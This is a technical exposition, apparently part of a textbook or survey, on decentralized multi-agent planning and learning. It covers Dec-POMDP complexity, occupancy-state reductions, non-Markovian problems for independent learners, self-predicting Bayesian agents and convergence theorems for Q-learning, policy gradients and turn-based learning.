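All other rewards are zero if the agents follow the procedure, and the threshold is zero. If a valid tiling exists, the agents can agree on it in advance and never receive a negative reward. For the converse, suppose that a joint policy never receives a negative reward. Since an agent doesn't know which of its bits will be checked, it must repeat its whole address correctly. It must also name a tile before it learns how the squares relate, so its answer for a square has to fit whatever the other agent would answer for that square or any neighbouring one. Bernstein and colleagues show that seeing one bit of the other's address does not let the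 agents avoid this constraint, so their answers must form a single valid tiling.

The environment must discard most of the address bits because storing them would require a separate state for every pair of squares. The Dec-MDP would then be exponentially larger than the tiling problem, and the translation would not show that solving Dec-MDPs is hard.

The problem would be easy for one controller that saw both addresses. It could name any two tiles that pass the test for that pair of squares, without needing a tiling of the whole board. In a Dec-POMDP, unlike a POMDP, an agent's best action after one history can depend on what it would have done after a different history, because its partner does not know which history occurred. Agent 1's answer for one square restricts agent 2's answers for the neighbouring squares, which in turn restrict agent 1's answers elsewhere. Similarly, in the tiger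 problem, whether agent 1 should open a door after hearing the tiger on the left depended on what agent 2 would do after hearing it on the right.

### Approximation and easier cases

The tiling proof applies to exact optima and does not show whether a nearly optimal policy is easier to find. On the 1,024-by-1,024 board, if the agents use a tiling with a single mismatch, the chance of drawing the two squares involved is on the order of one in a trillion, so the expected loss is negligible. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) cites a 2003 result by Rabinovich and colleagues that even approximating the optimum of a Dec-MDP is in the NEXP range of difficulty. This rules out an efficient method with a guarantee for every instance, but not methods that often work well. One such method keeps only a fixed number of partial policies per agent at each step.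 Its running time grows linearly with the horizon, but its result can be suboptimal.

Goldman and Zilberstein also look for restrictions that make exact planning easier. In their main example, two robots on a grid try to meet as soon as possible. Each robot knows its own position but cannot see the other, and a move sometimes fails. The robots' transitions are independent, because one robot's action does not affect where the other ends up:

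$$P(s_1', s_2' \mid s_1, s_2, a_1, a_2) = P_1(s_1' \mid s_1, a_1)\,P_2(s_2' \mid s_2, a_2)$$

The robots' observations are independent in the same sense. In such a Dec-MDP, a robot needs to remember only its current position and the time. On a 10-by-10 grid with a horizon of 20, a local policy is a table of $100 \times 20 = 2{,}000$ entries, instead of one entry for every possible sequence of positions. The number of possible tables is still enormous, but a planner can write down and check any one in polynomial time, which puts the problem in NP.

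If there is only one meeting place and every move carries the same penalty, each robot should take its own quickest route, so solving two separate single-agent problems gives the optimum. With several meeting places, the robots can solve these problems for each place and choose the best, provided that a robot never gains by changing its destination on the way. Without that condition, a robot whose moves have gone badly might do better by heading elsewhere, even though it can't tell its partner.

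Allen and Zilberstein's *Complexity of Decentralized Control* examines what happens when the independence is only partial. The table combines their results with those of Goldman and Zilberstein.

| Restriction on a Dec-MDP | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Each action has a cost, and the agents earn a bonus for reaching a goal | NEXP-complete |
| Separate rewards, but agents can affect each other's states or observations | NEXP-complete |
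| Independent transitions and observations, with a joint reward | NP-complete |
| The same, with one goal and equal action costs | P-complete |
| Free communication that reveals the state to every agent | P-complete |

Separating the rewards does not make the worst case easier if one agent's actions still affect what the other can do or see. Allen and Zilberstein prove that the problem stays NEXP-complete even when agents interact only through particular events, such as one agent finishing a task that the other needs before it can begin. In their hardness proof, the number of such dependencies can grow in proportion to the number of states, but the complexity falls if it grows only logarithmically.

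In the tiger problem, either agent can move the tiger by opening a door, so the problem does not fit the independent case. Its short-horizon versions can still be solved, because a worst-case theorem does not imply that every instance is hard.

### What an agent would have to believe

A belief over states is not enough for an agent in a team, because two histories can lead to the same belief about the state but different expectations about what the partner will do. Suppose agents A and B play the game in which either match earns 10, and before acting they both see a light that is randomly red or green. The light does not affect the payoffs and is not part of the state. If B plays b0 on green and b1 on red, A should play a0 on green and a1 on red. But the game has only one state, so A's belief over states is the same for both colors.

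What agent 1 needs is a joint belief over the state and agent 2's history. After agent 1 takes action $a_1$ and observes $o_1$, the belief changes as follows, up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1:

$$b_1'(s', h_2 a_2 o_2) \;\propto\; \sum_s b_1(s,h_2)\,\pi_2(a_2 \mid h_2)\,P(s' \mid s,\mathbf{a})\,O(\mathbf{o} \mid \mathbf{a},s')$$

The formula includes agent 2's policy $\pi_2$. If a planner has fixed that policy, agent 1 faces an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state consists of the environment's state and agent 2's history. Some planners solve this POMDP to compute the best reply to a fixed partner. If agent 2 is also choosing its policy by reasoning about agent 1, each agent needs a model of the other's model, and the recursion has no natural end.

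### Planning for the whole team at once

A planner can avoid the recursion by choosing rules for all agents at once. Nayyar and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees only the information all agents have in common. The coordinator gives each agent a "prescription", a rule that maps the agent's private information to an action.

Their smallest example has two controllers, each of which sees a shared bit and a private bit and then chooses one of two actions. A controller has four possible inputs and therefore $2^4 = 16$ strategies, which makes 256 pairs. The coordinator can treat the two values of the shared bit separately. Each controller has four prescriptions for each value, so there are 16 pairs to check per value, or 32 in total.

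Over several steps, the coordinator's problem is a POMDP. Its hidden state consists of the environment's state and the agents' private memories, and its actions are joint prescriptions. *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2019) defines the coordinator's belief as a probability distribution over the state and all the private memories. The more the agents share, the smaller their private memories become. If agents in the tiger problem shared their actions and sounds with a one-step delay, each agent's private memory would hold only its latest sound. The coordinator would then choose among $9 \times 9 = 81$ pairs of prescriptions at each step after the first, regardless of the horizon.

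When the agents share nothing while acting, the planner can still calculate how likely each combination of state and histories is under the plan so far. Dibangoye, Buffet and Simonin, in *Structural Results for Cooperative Decentralized Control Models*, use this distribution, which they call the occupancy state $\zeta$. For deterministic policies, *Multi-agent active perception with prediction rewards* (2020) uses an equivalent distribution over states and observation sequences only. At each step, the planner chooses a joint decision rule $\delta$, which consists of one rule per agent for turning its local history into an action. With $\mathbf{a} = \delta(\mathbf{h})$, the next occupancy state is

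$$\zeta'(s', \mathbf{h}\mathbf{a}\mathbf{o}) = \sum_s \zeta(s,\mathbf{h})\,P(s' \mid s,\mathbf{a})\,O(\mathbf{o} \mid \mathbf{a},s')$$

This update involves no chance, because the distribution already covers every possible outcome. The Dec-POMDP has become a deterministic MDP for a single planner, and its optimal values satisfy a standard equation, written here without discounting:

$$V_t(\zeta) = \max_{\delta}\left[\sum_{s,\mathbf{h}} \zeta(s,\mathbf{h})\,R(s,\delta(\mathbf{h})) + V_{t+1}(\zeta')\right]$$

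In the tiger problem, the first occupancy state gives probability 0.5 to each side. If both agents listen, the next occupancy state has eight entries, one for each combination of the two tiger positions and four pairs of sounds. The entry for "tiger left, both heard left" is $0.5 \times 0.7225 = 0.36125$. The planner has 9 joint decision rules to choose from at the first step, 81 at the second and 6,561 at the third. Their product is 4,782,969, which matches the earlier count of joint policies.

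The reduction therefore gives the planner a way to compare candidates, though it does not remove any. Once the remaining decision rules are fixed, the expected return is a linear function of $\zeta$. The optimal value is the maximum of finitely many such functions, so it is piecewise linear and convex. A calculation at one occupancy state therefore gives a lower bound at all the others. Dibangoye and colleagues describe an algorithm that uses this property and performs well on medium-sized test problems. The occupancy state still grows exponentially, though, reaching about two million entries after ten rounds of joint listening. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) has the planner choose the agents' decision rules one after another, and proves that the optimal value functions remain piecewise linear and convex. At the third step of the tiger problem, the planner would choose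 twice among 81 rules instead of once among 6,561 pairs.

### A known model and an agreed plan

Computing an occupancy state requires the transition and observation probabilities. Garrido-Merchán therefore calls the reduction a planning tool that can be used for learning only under additional assumptions about the model. The computation also requires every agent's decision rule, since these rules determine which histories are likely. Goldman and Zilberstein justify this requirement by assuming that cooperative agents can share information fully before they act, even if they cannot do so afterwards.

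The agents must also follow the same plan. Nayyar and colleagues' coordinator need not exist, because every agent has the common information and can work out the prescriptions itself. But if several joint policies are optimal, as in the game where either match earns 10, the agents need a shared rule for choosing one. Oliehoek and colleagues point out that the agents can agree on an order of preference beforehand.

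None of these theorems describes how agents could learn a joint policy from their own experience. The closest planning procedure improves one policy at a time by computing a reply to the partners' policies, which are known and stay fixed during the computation. Independent learners know neither the model nor their partners' policies, and they all change their own policies at the same time.

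## The problem that one learner faces while its partners learn

An independent learner's partners affect it only through its own observations and rewards, so the problem it has to solve depends on how they behave. The problem is an ordinary POMDP if their behaviour is fixed, but it keeps changing if they are learning too.

### Partners with fixed policies

Suppose agent 1 is learning and agent 2 follows a fixed local policy $\pi_2$. Agent 1 has the local history $h_1$ and is considering action $a_1$. What it will observe and earn also depends on the state and on agent 2's action, which depends on agent 2's history. Agent 1 sees none of these, but the joint belief $b_1(s,h_2)$ from the previous section gives a probability for each combination of state and partner history. Let $R(r \mid s,\mathbf{a})$ be the probability of reward $r$. Summing over everything hidden gives

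$$\Pr(o_1, r \mid h_1, a_1) = \sum_{s,h_2} b_1(s,h_2) \sum_{a_2} \pi_2(a_2 \mid h_2)\, R(r \mid s,\mathbf{a}) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\mathbf{a}) \sum_{o_2} O(\mathbf{o} \mid \mathbf{a},s')$$

This assumes that the reward and the next state are drawn independently given the state and the joint action. If the agents see their rewards, their histories include them, and each belief update gains the factor $R(r \mid s,\mathbf{a})$. The left-hand side contains only agent 1's own history, action, observation and reward. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) call this function the agent's "personal environment".

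Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, write the same problem as a POMDP. Its hidden state is the pair $(s,h_2)$, which changes as follows:

$$\bar{P}(s', h_2 a_2 o_2 \mid s, h_2, a_1) = \pi_2(a_2 \mid h_2)\, P(s' \mid s,\mathbf{a}) \sum_{o_1} O(\mathbf{o} \mid \mathbf{a},s')$$

These probabilities depend only on the current pair and agent 1's action, and they are the same in every episode. The new pair includes agent 2's latest action and observation, so it also determines the probability of agent 1's observation. Agent 1 can therefore use any method for single-agent POMDPs.

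In the tiger problem, suppose both agents have listened once, agent 1 heard the tiger on the left, and one step remains. The table gives agent 1's expected reward with each of two fixed partners.

| Agent 1's action | Agent 2 opens the door away from its sound | Agent 2 listens again |
|---|---|---|
| Listen | −7.5 | −2 |
| Open right | −12.175 | −7.5 |
| Open left | −78.325 | −84.5 |

Agent 1's history and the task are the same in both columns. Only agent 2's policy differs, and each policy gives agent 1 a different POMDP.

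The number of hidden states grows exponentially with time, reaching 2,048 after ten steps against a deterministic partner in the tiger problem. *Solving infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) avoids this growth by giving each agent a finite-state controller, a small machine whose current node determines the action and whose next node depends on the observation. The hidden state then consists of the environment's state, the partner's node and the learner's latest observation. With a five-node partner, the tiger problem has at most $2 \times 5 \times 2 = 20$ such states, however long it lasts.

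The planner of You et al. improves one controller at a time, like the one-agent-at-a-time method in the previous section. Each agent therefore faces a fixed problem during its turn, but independent learners usually do not take turns.

### Partners that change

Let $\pi_2^k$ be agent 2's policy in episode $k$. The formula for agent 1's next observation and reward still holds with $\pi_2^k$ in place of $\pi_2$, but its result now depends on $k$. If agent 1 takes the same action after the same history within an episode, the consequences can differ between episode 10 and episode 1,000.

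The game in which either match earns 10 shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose B is a Q-learner that values each of its two actions at 5 and has a learning rate of 0.1. It picks a random action with probability 0.2 and otherwise picks the higher-valued action, breaking ties at random, so it plays b0 with probability 0.5 in the first round.

Suppose A plays a0 in that round. If B played b0, the reward of 10 raises B's estimate for b0 to 5.5. If B played b1, the reward of 0 lowers its estimate for b1 to 4.5. In both cases b0 now has the higher estimate, so B plays it next with probability $0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9$. If A had played a1 instead, B would favour b1.

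| | Probability that B plays b0 | Average reward for a0 | Average reward for a1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Round 2, if A played a0 in round 1 | 0.9 | 9 | 1 |
| Round 2, if A played a1 in round 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 9 |

The game has only one state, so A's Q-table has one entry for a0, and no single value is correct for all three rows. The probabilities become fixed again if the hidden state includes B's two estimates. These are (5, 5) in the first round, and either (5.5, 5) or (5, 4.5) after A has played a0. B's update rule determines how each reward changes the estimates. If B's learning rate or exploration falls over time, the hidden state must also include the round number.

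The changes make it harder for A to choose a learning rate. Suppose A plays a0 a hundred times while B's probability is 0.5 and a hundred times after it has moved to 0.9. With a learning rate of $1/n$ at the $n$-th play, which satisfies the usual conditions for convergence, A's estimate is the average of all its rewards from a0. The expected value of that average is 7, although the expected reward from a0 is now 9. With a constant rate of 0.1, an estimate of 5 rises to about 7.6 on average after ten plays at the new probability, but it keeps fluctuating even if B never changes again.

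### Why the learner's world is not Markovian

*The World of Independent Learners Is Not Markovian* (Laurent, Matignon and Le Fort-Piat, 2011) gives formal conditions under which a learning partner breaks the Markov property for an independent learner. The analysis uses the ideas that learning paths can diverge, so that different courses of play leave the partner with different policies, and that the learner can observe the effects of the partner's actions. Both are present in the game above, where A's first action determines which action B favors, and B's choices affect A's rewards. If B's actions had no effect on A's observations or rewards, B's learning would not matter to A.

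This goes further than saying that the environment drifts. If the environment's probabilities changed on a fixed timetable, adding the time to the state would make it Markovian. In the game above, knowing that it is round 2 does not determine B's probability of playing b0, which is 0.9 or 0.1 depending on what A did. Matignon and colleagues make the same argument for Markov games, where past play affects the partners' choices and therefore what happens when the learner returns to a state.

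The learner may not be able to tell that anything has changed. Matignon and colleagues point out that an unexpected reward can result from a partner's new policy, a partner's exploration, or randomness in the game itself. Suppose B has settled on b0 but still plays b1 a tenth of the time. If A always plays a0, it has about a 7% chance of earning nothing in at least three of ten rounds, even though B's policy has not changed.

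Exploration becomes a bigger source of noise as the team grows. If each of $n$ agents explores with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance that at least one of them explores is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If each agent explores independently with probability $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the probability that at least one explores at a given step is 19% with two agents and 52% with seven. An agent that adapts too quickly to a partner's exploration changes its own policy for no good reason, and the partner may then adapt to that change. Matignon and colleagues call this the "alter-exploration problem".

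### What the Dec-POMDP leaves unspecified

The game did not include B's learning rule. Two teams can face the same Dec-POMDP, with the same best return and team-optimal policies, and still differ in everything listed in the table below.

| Left open | Possibilities | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Update rule | Q-learning, or a best reply to the partner's past frequencies | How a partner responds to a reward |
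| Timing of updates | Every step, every episode, or in turns | When the learner's problem changes |
| Access to the reward in training | Every agent, or one central algorithm | Whether agents can learn separately |
| Shared random numbers | A common seed, or none | Whether agents can explore together |
| Agreed labels | Matching names for actions, or arbitrary names | Whether a rule based on names can coordinate the agents |
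| Knowledge of the model | The full tuple, or only experience | Whether an agent can plan before it acts |
| Knowledge of partners | Aware of them, or not | Whether an agent can look for a learner behind a change |

A shared seed cannot raise the best expected return, as explained earlier, but it can make a good joint policy easier to find. You et al. mention an earlier planning method that includes a "correlation device", which gives all agents the same pseudo-random numbers. Learners could use such numbers to explore in the same rounds. Matignon et al. list exploring in unison as one way to deal with alter-exploration.

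How much the shared numbers help can depend on how the actions are labeled. In the game where either match earns 10, suppose A and B receive the same random bit each round and each plays the action with that number. They match every time. If someone swaps the names of B's two actions, the task is the same for a planner, but the agents now never match. Experiments that pair separately trained agents test what happens without agreed labels.

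### Can a larger state include the learning?

Formally, all of this fits into a POMDP with a larger state. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling place no restriction on how partners turn their histories into actions, and they note that a partner's policy could itself be a learning algorithm such as Q-learning. The history must then cover all of training and include the rewards, as with the 50-round trial discussed earlier.

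Some definitions of a policy explicitly allow for this. In *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026), agents act on an internal "agent state" instead of their full histories. *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (2025) defines such a policy by two functions, one that chooses the action and one that updates the memory. If B's memory holds its Q-table, the update function is B's learning rule.

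The larger problem can also have a different solution. In the game with payoffs of 10 and 2, suppose B values b0 at 1 and b1 at 1.5, with the same learning rate and exploration as before. B plays b1 with probability 0.9, so A earns an average of 1 from a0 and 1.8 from a1. An independent learner with accurate estimates favours a1, and each reward of 2 then strengthens B's preference for b1.

If A plays a0 every round instead, each b1 earns B nothing and lowers B's estimate for b1 by a tenth, from 1.5 to 1.35, 1.22, 1.09 and 0.98. A single exploratory b0 earns 10 and raises B's estimate for b0 from 1 to 1.9. B therefore prefers b0 by the fifth round at the latest, and from then on a0 earns an average of 9. Solving the larger POMDP would show that A gains by teaching B. An ordinary independent learner misses this because it treats B as part of the environment.

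Representing the partner's learning in this way has several drawbacks. The most obvious is that the representation can be very large. In the game above, B has four possible combinations of action and reward per round when either match earns 10, so a trial of 50 rounds has $4^{50}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible histories. B's Q-table summarizes them in two numbers, but many partners have no such short summary. In the experiments of Weis and colleagues, described below, the recurrent part of each agent's neural network has more than 60,000 weights. In their 2019 paper, Oliehoek and colleagues compare the task to carrying a table with someone while reasoning about the inner workings of that person's brain and everything they see, which they consider infeasible in general.

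The learner also has to know the partner's update rule or infer it from experience, and experience is scarcer than in an ordinary POMDP. A new episode can restart the environment, but it does not reset B's estimates. Those estimates may take a particular pair of values only once during training, which is too rare for Q-learning's convergence proof to apply.

The reply also changes the model under discussion. If B switches from Q-learning to another learning rule, the transition probabilities of the larger POMDP change, but the task's Dec-POMDP stays the same. The larger state can represent a learning partner only after someone has specified that partner, and the task's tuple does not specify it.

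Researchers have nevertheless built agents that take their partners' learning into account. Weis and colleagues divide the existing methods into two groups. Some calculate how the agent's behaviour will change the partner's next update, which requires assumptions about the partner's learning rule. Others treat many of the partner's updates as one long episode, which requires one agent to learn slowly while the other learns fast. If both agents use a method from the first group, their assumptions can be inconsistent, because each assumes its partner is a simpler learner than it is.

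### Agents that also predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues look for a theory in which every agent can model the others without such inconsistencies. They start with a Bayesian agent, which has a list of possible personal environments and a probability for each. After every step, the agent raises the probability of the environments that predicted its observation and reward well. An environment on the list can depend on the whole history, so it can contain partners that learn. The agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities if the true environment was on the list with a positive probability from the start, an assumption called the grain of truth.

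With two such agents, the assumption is hard to satisfy. Agent 1's list has to contain agent 2's actual policy, which is a best reply to agent 2's beliefs about agent 1. If that policy is missing, adding it changes agent 1's beliefs and therefore its best reply. Agent 2's list may not contain this new reply, and adding it changes agent 2's policy in turn. The lists therefore have to include, from the start, the policies of agents that reason with those same lists.

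The agents of Meulemans and colleagues predict their own actions as well as their observations and rewards. Each hypothesis is a "universe" $\lambda$, which gives probabilities for both. Let $w(\lambda \mid h)$ be the agent's belief in a universe after history $h$, and let $\rho$ be its average prediction over all of them. When the agent considers an action $a$, it treats the action as evidence about which universe it is in:

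$$w(\lambda \mid h,a) = w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}$$

It then uses the new weights to predict what it will observe and earn.

The game with payoffs of 10 and 2 shows how this can change a decision. Suppose A considers two universes. In the first, each agent independently plays its 0-action with probability 0.9. In the second, each plays its 1-action with probability 0.9. A gives the first universe a probability of 0.05.

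| How A predicts B | Expected reward for a0 | Expected reward for a1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring its own action | 1.40 | 1.72 |
| Treating its own action as evidence | 3.57 | 1.79 |

If A ignores its own action, it expects B to play b0 with probability 0.14 and chooses a1. If A considers a0 and treats that as evidence, the first universe becomes more likely, and the predicted probability of b0 rises to about 0.36. A then chooses a0. If B reasons the same way, the team earns 10 instead of 2.

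A's action doesn't cause B's in either universe. The reasoning helps only if the agents really are alike. If B plays b1 nine times out of ten whatever A does, a0 earns an average of 1 and a1 an average of 1.8. Meulemans and colleagues defend the approach on the grounds that many AI agents may share a base model. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma between two exact copies of an agent, where each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Under a standard analysis, which treats the copy's choice as independent, the agent should defect. But an agent that knows its opponent is a copy can expect it to make the same choice, and therefore cooperates.

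The main results of Meulemans and colleagues describe what agents converge to if the grain of truth holds. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that ordinary Bayesian agents come close to playing a Nash equilibrium in a repeated game where everyone sees all actions and knows their own payoffs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that self-predicting agents come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is a best reply to its own beliefs and those beliefs are nearly correct about the play that actually occurs. With partial observability, the agents' different histories act like private but correlated messages, and the result holds for a version of the equilibrium that allows for such messages.

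To satisfy the grain of truth condition, Meulemans and colleagues construct a predictor that can make consistent predictions about universes whose agents use the same predictor. They prove that such a predictor exists with a prior covering all computable universes. The predictor is an idealization because exact Bayesian updating over this class is far beyond any practical learner. Neural networks instead learn by gradient descent on batches of data, and it is an open problem whether this can approximate the ideal well enough.

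Even the ideal agent can be stuck with a bad policy. It may believe that any departure from its current behaviour leads to a terrible reward, so it never departs and never finds out whether this is true. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy in any environment, some beliefs make that policy the agent's best response. Extra exploration can correct such beliefs, but random exploration can do lasting damage.

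None of these results requires a common reward, so they do not guarantee that a team will learn a team-optimal policy. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, for example, does not rule out (a1, b1) in the game with payoffs of 10 and 2.

### Learning to recognize a partner

Weis and colleagues tested a practical version of these ideas on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each, and two who defect earn 0. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. The agents adapt to their partner within each episode.

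During training, each learning agent played half its episodes against another learner and half against a simple partner. Five random numbers set this partner's probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Weis and colleagues compared two learning methods, one of which was advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard independent learner that adjusts its policy towards actions that brought more reward than expected.

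The other method, predictive policy improvement, is based on the theory of self-predicting agents. A neural network learns to predict the agent's own actions as well as its observations and rewards. To choose an action, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimates the value $\hat{Q}(h,a)$ of each option. It then acts with probabilities

$$\pi(a \mid h) \propto p(a \mid h)\, e^{\beta \hat{Q}(h,a)}$$

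where $p(a \mid h)$ is the network's prediction of its own action and $\beta$ sets how strongly the values count. The agents play 20,000 games, retrain the network on all the games so far, and repeat this for 30 phases.

Both methods led to cooperation between learners across ten random seeds. The agents ended up defecting when they could see which partner they were facing, and also when they trained only against each other. Weis and colleagues conclude that cooperation depends on having to work out the partner's strategy from its behaviour.

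They tested their explanation in stages. Agents trained only against the simple partners learned to find a good reply to each within an episode. A new agent trained against one of these adaptive agents learned to exploit it by steering it into cooperating on unequal terms. When two such exploiters trained together, each made the other more cooperative. With A2C, this last stage was unstable, and some runs later fell back into mutual defection.

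The experiments cover one small game with conflicting interests, so they are only indirect evidence about teams. With a common reward, neither agent can gain by exploiting the other, but inferring what a partner is doing and influencing how it adapts could still be useful, as when A taught B to play b0. Weis and colleagues also draw each agent's reward separately, so in a task with a single random reward for the whole team, that reward would have to enter through the state.

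A local policy can include a partner's adaptation within an episode but not the weight updates between episodes, so the partner's policy still changes during training, as it does for any independent learner.

Weis and colleagues also analyse the equilibria of predictive policy improvement. In what they call a predictive equilibrium, each agent's network predicts as well as it can the games that the agents' policies produce. They prove that such an equilibrium exists if agents may randomize over networks, and that a local version exists under standard continuity assumptions. If the predictions are perfect, a predictive equilibrium is also a subjective embedded equilibrium.

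Such an equilibrium can still be poor for a team. The formula for $\pi(a \mid h)$ multiplies the value of an action by the predicted probability of taking it, so an agent never tries an action that the network gives zero probability. In the game with payoffs of 10 and 2, two agents that are certain they will play (a1, b1) keep earning 2, and all their predictions are correct.

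## Theorems about what independent learners reach

When all agents learn at once, the problem each one faces keeps changing, so the convergence proof for single-agent Q-learning does not apply. Theorems about independent learners therefore need extra assumptions, either about the task or about how and when the agents change their policies. The table lists the main positive results for teams.

| Method | What each agent observes | What the agents have in common | Where learning leads |
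|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning in a repeated game | Its own action and the reward | Exploration that fades at a suitable pace | A Nash equilibrium |
| Separate gradient ascent | Its own actions and observations, and the reward | Simultaneous updates from the same reward | A local optimum of the expected return |
| Learning in turns | Its own actions and observations, and the reward | An order of turns | A Nash equilibrium, if every turn finds a best reply |
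| Learning in phases | The state, its own action and the reward | The start and end of each phase | The team optimum, most of the time |
| Learning with history windows | Its own actions and observations, and the reward | The same algorithm and schedule | An approximate Nash equilibrium |

### Q-learning in a repeated game

Claus and Boutilier state a convergence theorem for one-state games with a common reward. It has four conditions:

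1. The learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum.
2. Each agent tries each of its actions infinitely often.
3. Every action has a positive probability in every round.
4. The probability that an agent picks an action other than the one it currently values most falls to zero.

The first two conditions are the usual ones for Q-learning. A learning rate of $1/t$ in round $t$ satisfies the first, because $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ grows without limit while $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots$ stays below 1.65. The third prevents the agents from exploring in a fixed pattern that keeps their actions correlated. The fourth ensures that each agent eventually acts on what it has learned.

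Let $E_t$ be the probability that the agents play a deterministic Nash equilibrium in round $t$. Under these conditions, for any $\delta, \varepsilon > 0$ there is a round $T$ such that, for all $t > T$,

$$\Pr(|E_t - 1| < \varepsilon) > 1 - \delta$$

The theorem covers both independent learners and joint-action learners. Claus and Boutilier support it with an informal argument about exploration. Suppose each agent explores with probability $1/t$ in round $t$. Each explores infinitely often, but the expected number of rounds in which two agents explore together is only about 1.64. Agents can leave an equilibrium only after a dense run of exploratory moves, which becomes increasingly unlikely. Away from an equilibrium, one agent exploring alone can find a better action. For example, suppose A favours a0 and B favours b1 in the game where either match earns 10. The first agent to try its other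 action while its partner keeps playing its favoured one earns 10. In the climbing game, which the next section describes, Claus and Boutilier observed agents reaching an equilibrium through a series of such moves.

Fading exploration also slows convergence. With a probability of $1/t$, an agent explores on average about 14 times in the first million rounds and 0.7 times in the second million. A team that has to make several changes before it reaches an equilibrium may wait longer for each one. By then the learning rate has fallen too, so new rewards have little effect on the old estimates. Joint-action learners are also slow to change their beliefs, which they base on long records. In the game with payoffs of 10 and 2, A should switch to a0 once it expects b0 with a probability above $1/6$. If A has seen b1 a thousand times and B then switches to b0 for good, A's estimate of that probability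 passes $1/6$ only after 200 more rounds.

The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach, so they may settle on (a1, b1). Claus and Boutilier think little can be done about this for independent learners.

### Separate gradient ascent

Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters $w_i$ of each agent's policy directly, without a table of action values, using gradient ascent to move every parameter in the direction that raises the expected return. In *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (2000), Peshkin, Kim and colleagues proved that agents can do this separately and still take exactly the steps a central algorithm would take.

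A central algorithm that does not know the model can estimate the gradient from an episode by

$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \sum_{\tau \le t} \frac{\partial}{\partial w} \ln \pi(\mathbf{a}_\tau \mid \mathbf{h}_\tau)$$

A positive reward thus makes the actions that preceded it more likely. When the joint policy is a product of local policies, its logarithm is a sum, and only one term of the sum depends on agent $i$'s parameters:

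$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i} \ln \prod_j \pi_j(a_j \mid h_j) = \frac{\partial}{\partial w_i} \ln \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

Agent $i$ can therefore compute its part of the joint gradient from its own history and the reward. The agents do not need to know that others exist, but they must all learn at the same time, with the same learning rate. They must also receive the same sampled reward, because with separate draws their updates would match those of the central algorithm only on average. The theorem covers partial observability and any number of agents.

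What the agents gain from this equivalence is a guarantee of reaching a local optimum. In the game with payoffs of 10 and 2, let $p$ be the probability of a0 and $q$ the probability of b0. Then

$$J = 10pq + 2(1-p)(1-q), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = 12q - 2, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q} = 12p - 2$$

If both agents start with probabilities of 0.5, both derivatives are 4 and the expected return rises to 10. If both start at 0.1, both derivatives are −0.8, so the probabilities fall to zero and the expected return rises only from 1.72 to 2. For small, equal steps, the line $p + q = 1/3$ separates the starting points that lead to 10 from those that lead to 2.

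The agents stop at 2 because they choose their actions separately, not because they learn separately. A central algorithm that adjusts $p$ and $q$ also stops at 2. A controller that could set the probabilities of the four cells directly would raise the return by moving any amount of probability from (a1, b1) to (a0, b0).

Peshkin and colleagues also prove that some local optima are not Nash equilibria, using an example where the return has two peaks along one agent's parameter. An agent on the lower peak would gain by jumping to the higher one, but every small step lowers the return. They state that every strict Nash equilibrium, one where any change by a single agent lowers the return, is a local optimum. Their proof considers only changes by one agent at a time, which is enough for a deterministic equilibrium such as (a1, b1) but not in general. For example, the function $-x^2 - y^2 + 3xy$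 falls when either variable alone moves away from zero but rises when both move together.

Peshkin and colleagues tested the method on a task in which agent 1 first chooses between a safe reward of 5 and a second stage. In the second stage, the agents earn 10 if their actions match and lose 10 otherwise. If agent 2 plays each action there with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, agent 1 does best to take the safe reward. Agent 2 then earns 5 regardless of its policy, so it has no reason to commit to one action. Still, the reward came close to 10 in all ten runs. The policies could not give any action a probability of exactly zero, so agent 1 occasionally entered the second stage, which gave agent 2 a reason to commit.

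### Learning in turns

Another way to keep a learner's problem fixed is to let only one agent learn at a time. *Informed Initial Policies for Learning in Finite Horizon Dec-POMDPs* (Kraemer and Banerjee, 2012) applies this to Q-learning. One agent learns values for its own histories while the others follow fixed policies, and then the next agent learns. During each turn the learner faces the ordinary POMDP described in the previous section, so the single-agent convergence theorem applies.

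If agents take turns learning and every turn ends with a best reply, the process matches the planning method that improves one agent's policy at a time. If agents also change their policies only for a strict improvement, the process must stop at a Nash equilibrium, because there are finitely many deterministic joint policies. Kraemer and Banerjee compare the process to hill climbing in which a different agent takes each step. They expect it to end at a locally optimal equilibrium but do not state this as a theorem.

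The final result depends on the policies that agents follow before their first turn. Kraemer and Banerjee start from the best fixed sequence of joint actions, which ignores all observations. The table shows their results for the three-step tiger problem after about 234,000 episodes, averaged over 50 runs. The relative error is the distance from the optimal return of 5.19, divided by 5.19.

| Method | Relative error |
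|---|---|
| Turns, starting from the best fixed sequence | 0.000 |
| Both agents learning at once | 0.136 |
| Turns, starting from uniformly random actions | 1.054 |
| Turns, starting from a random deterministic policy | 6.019 |

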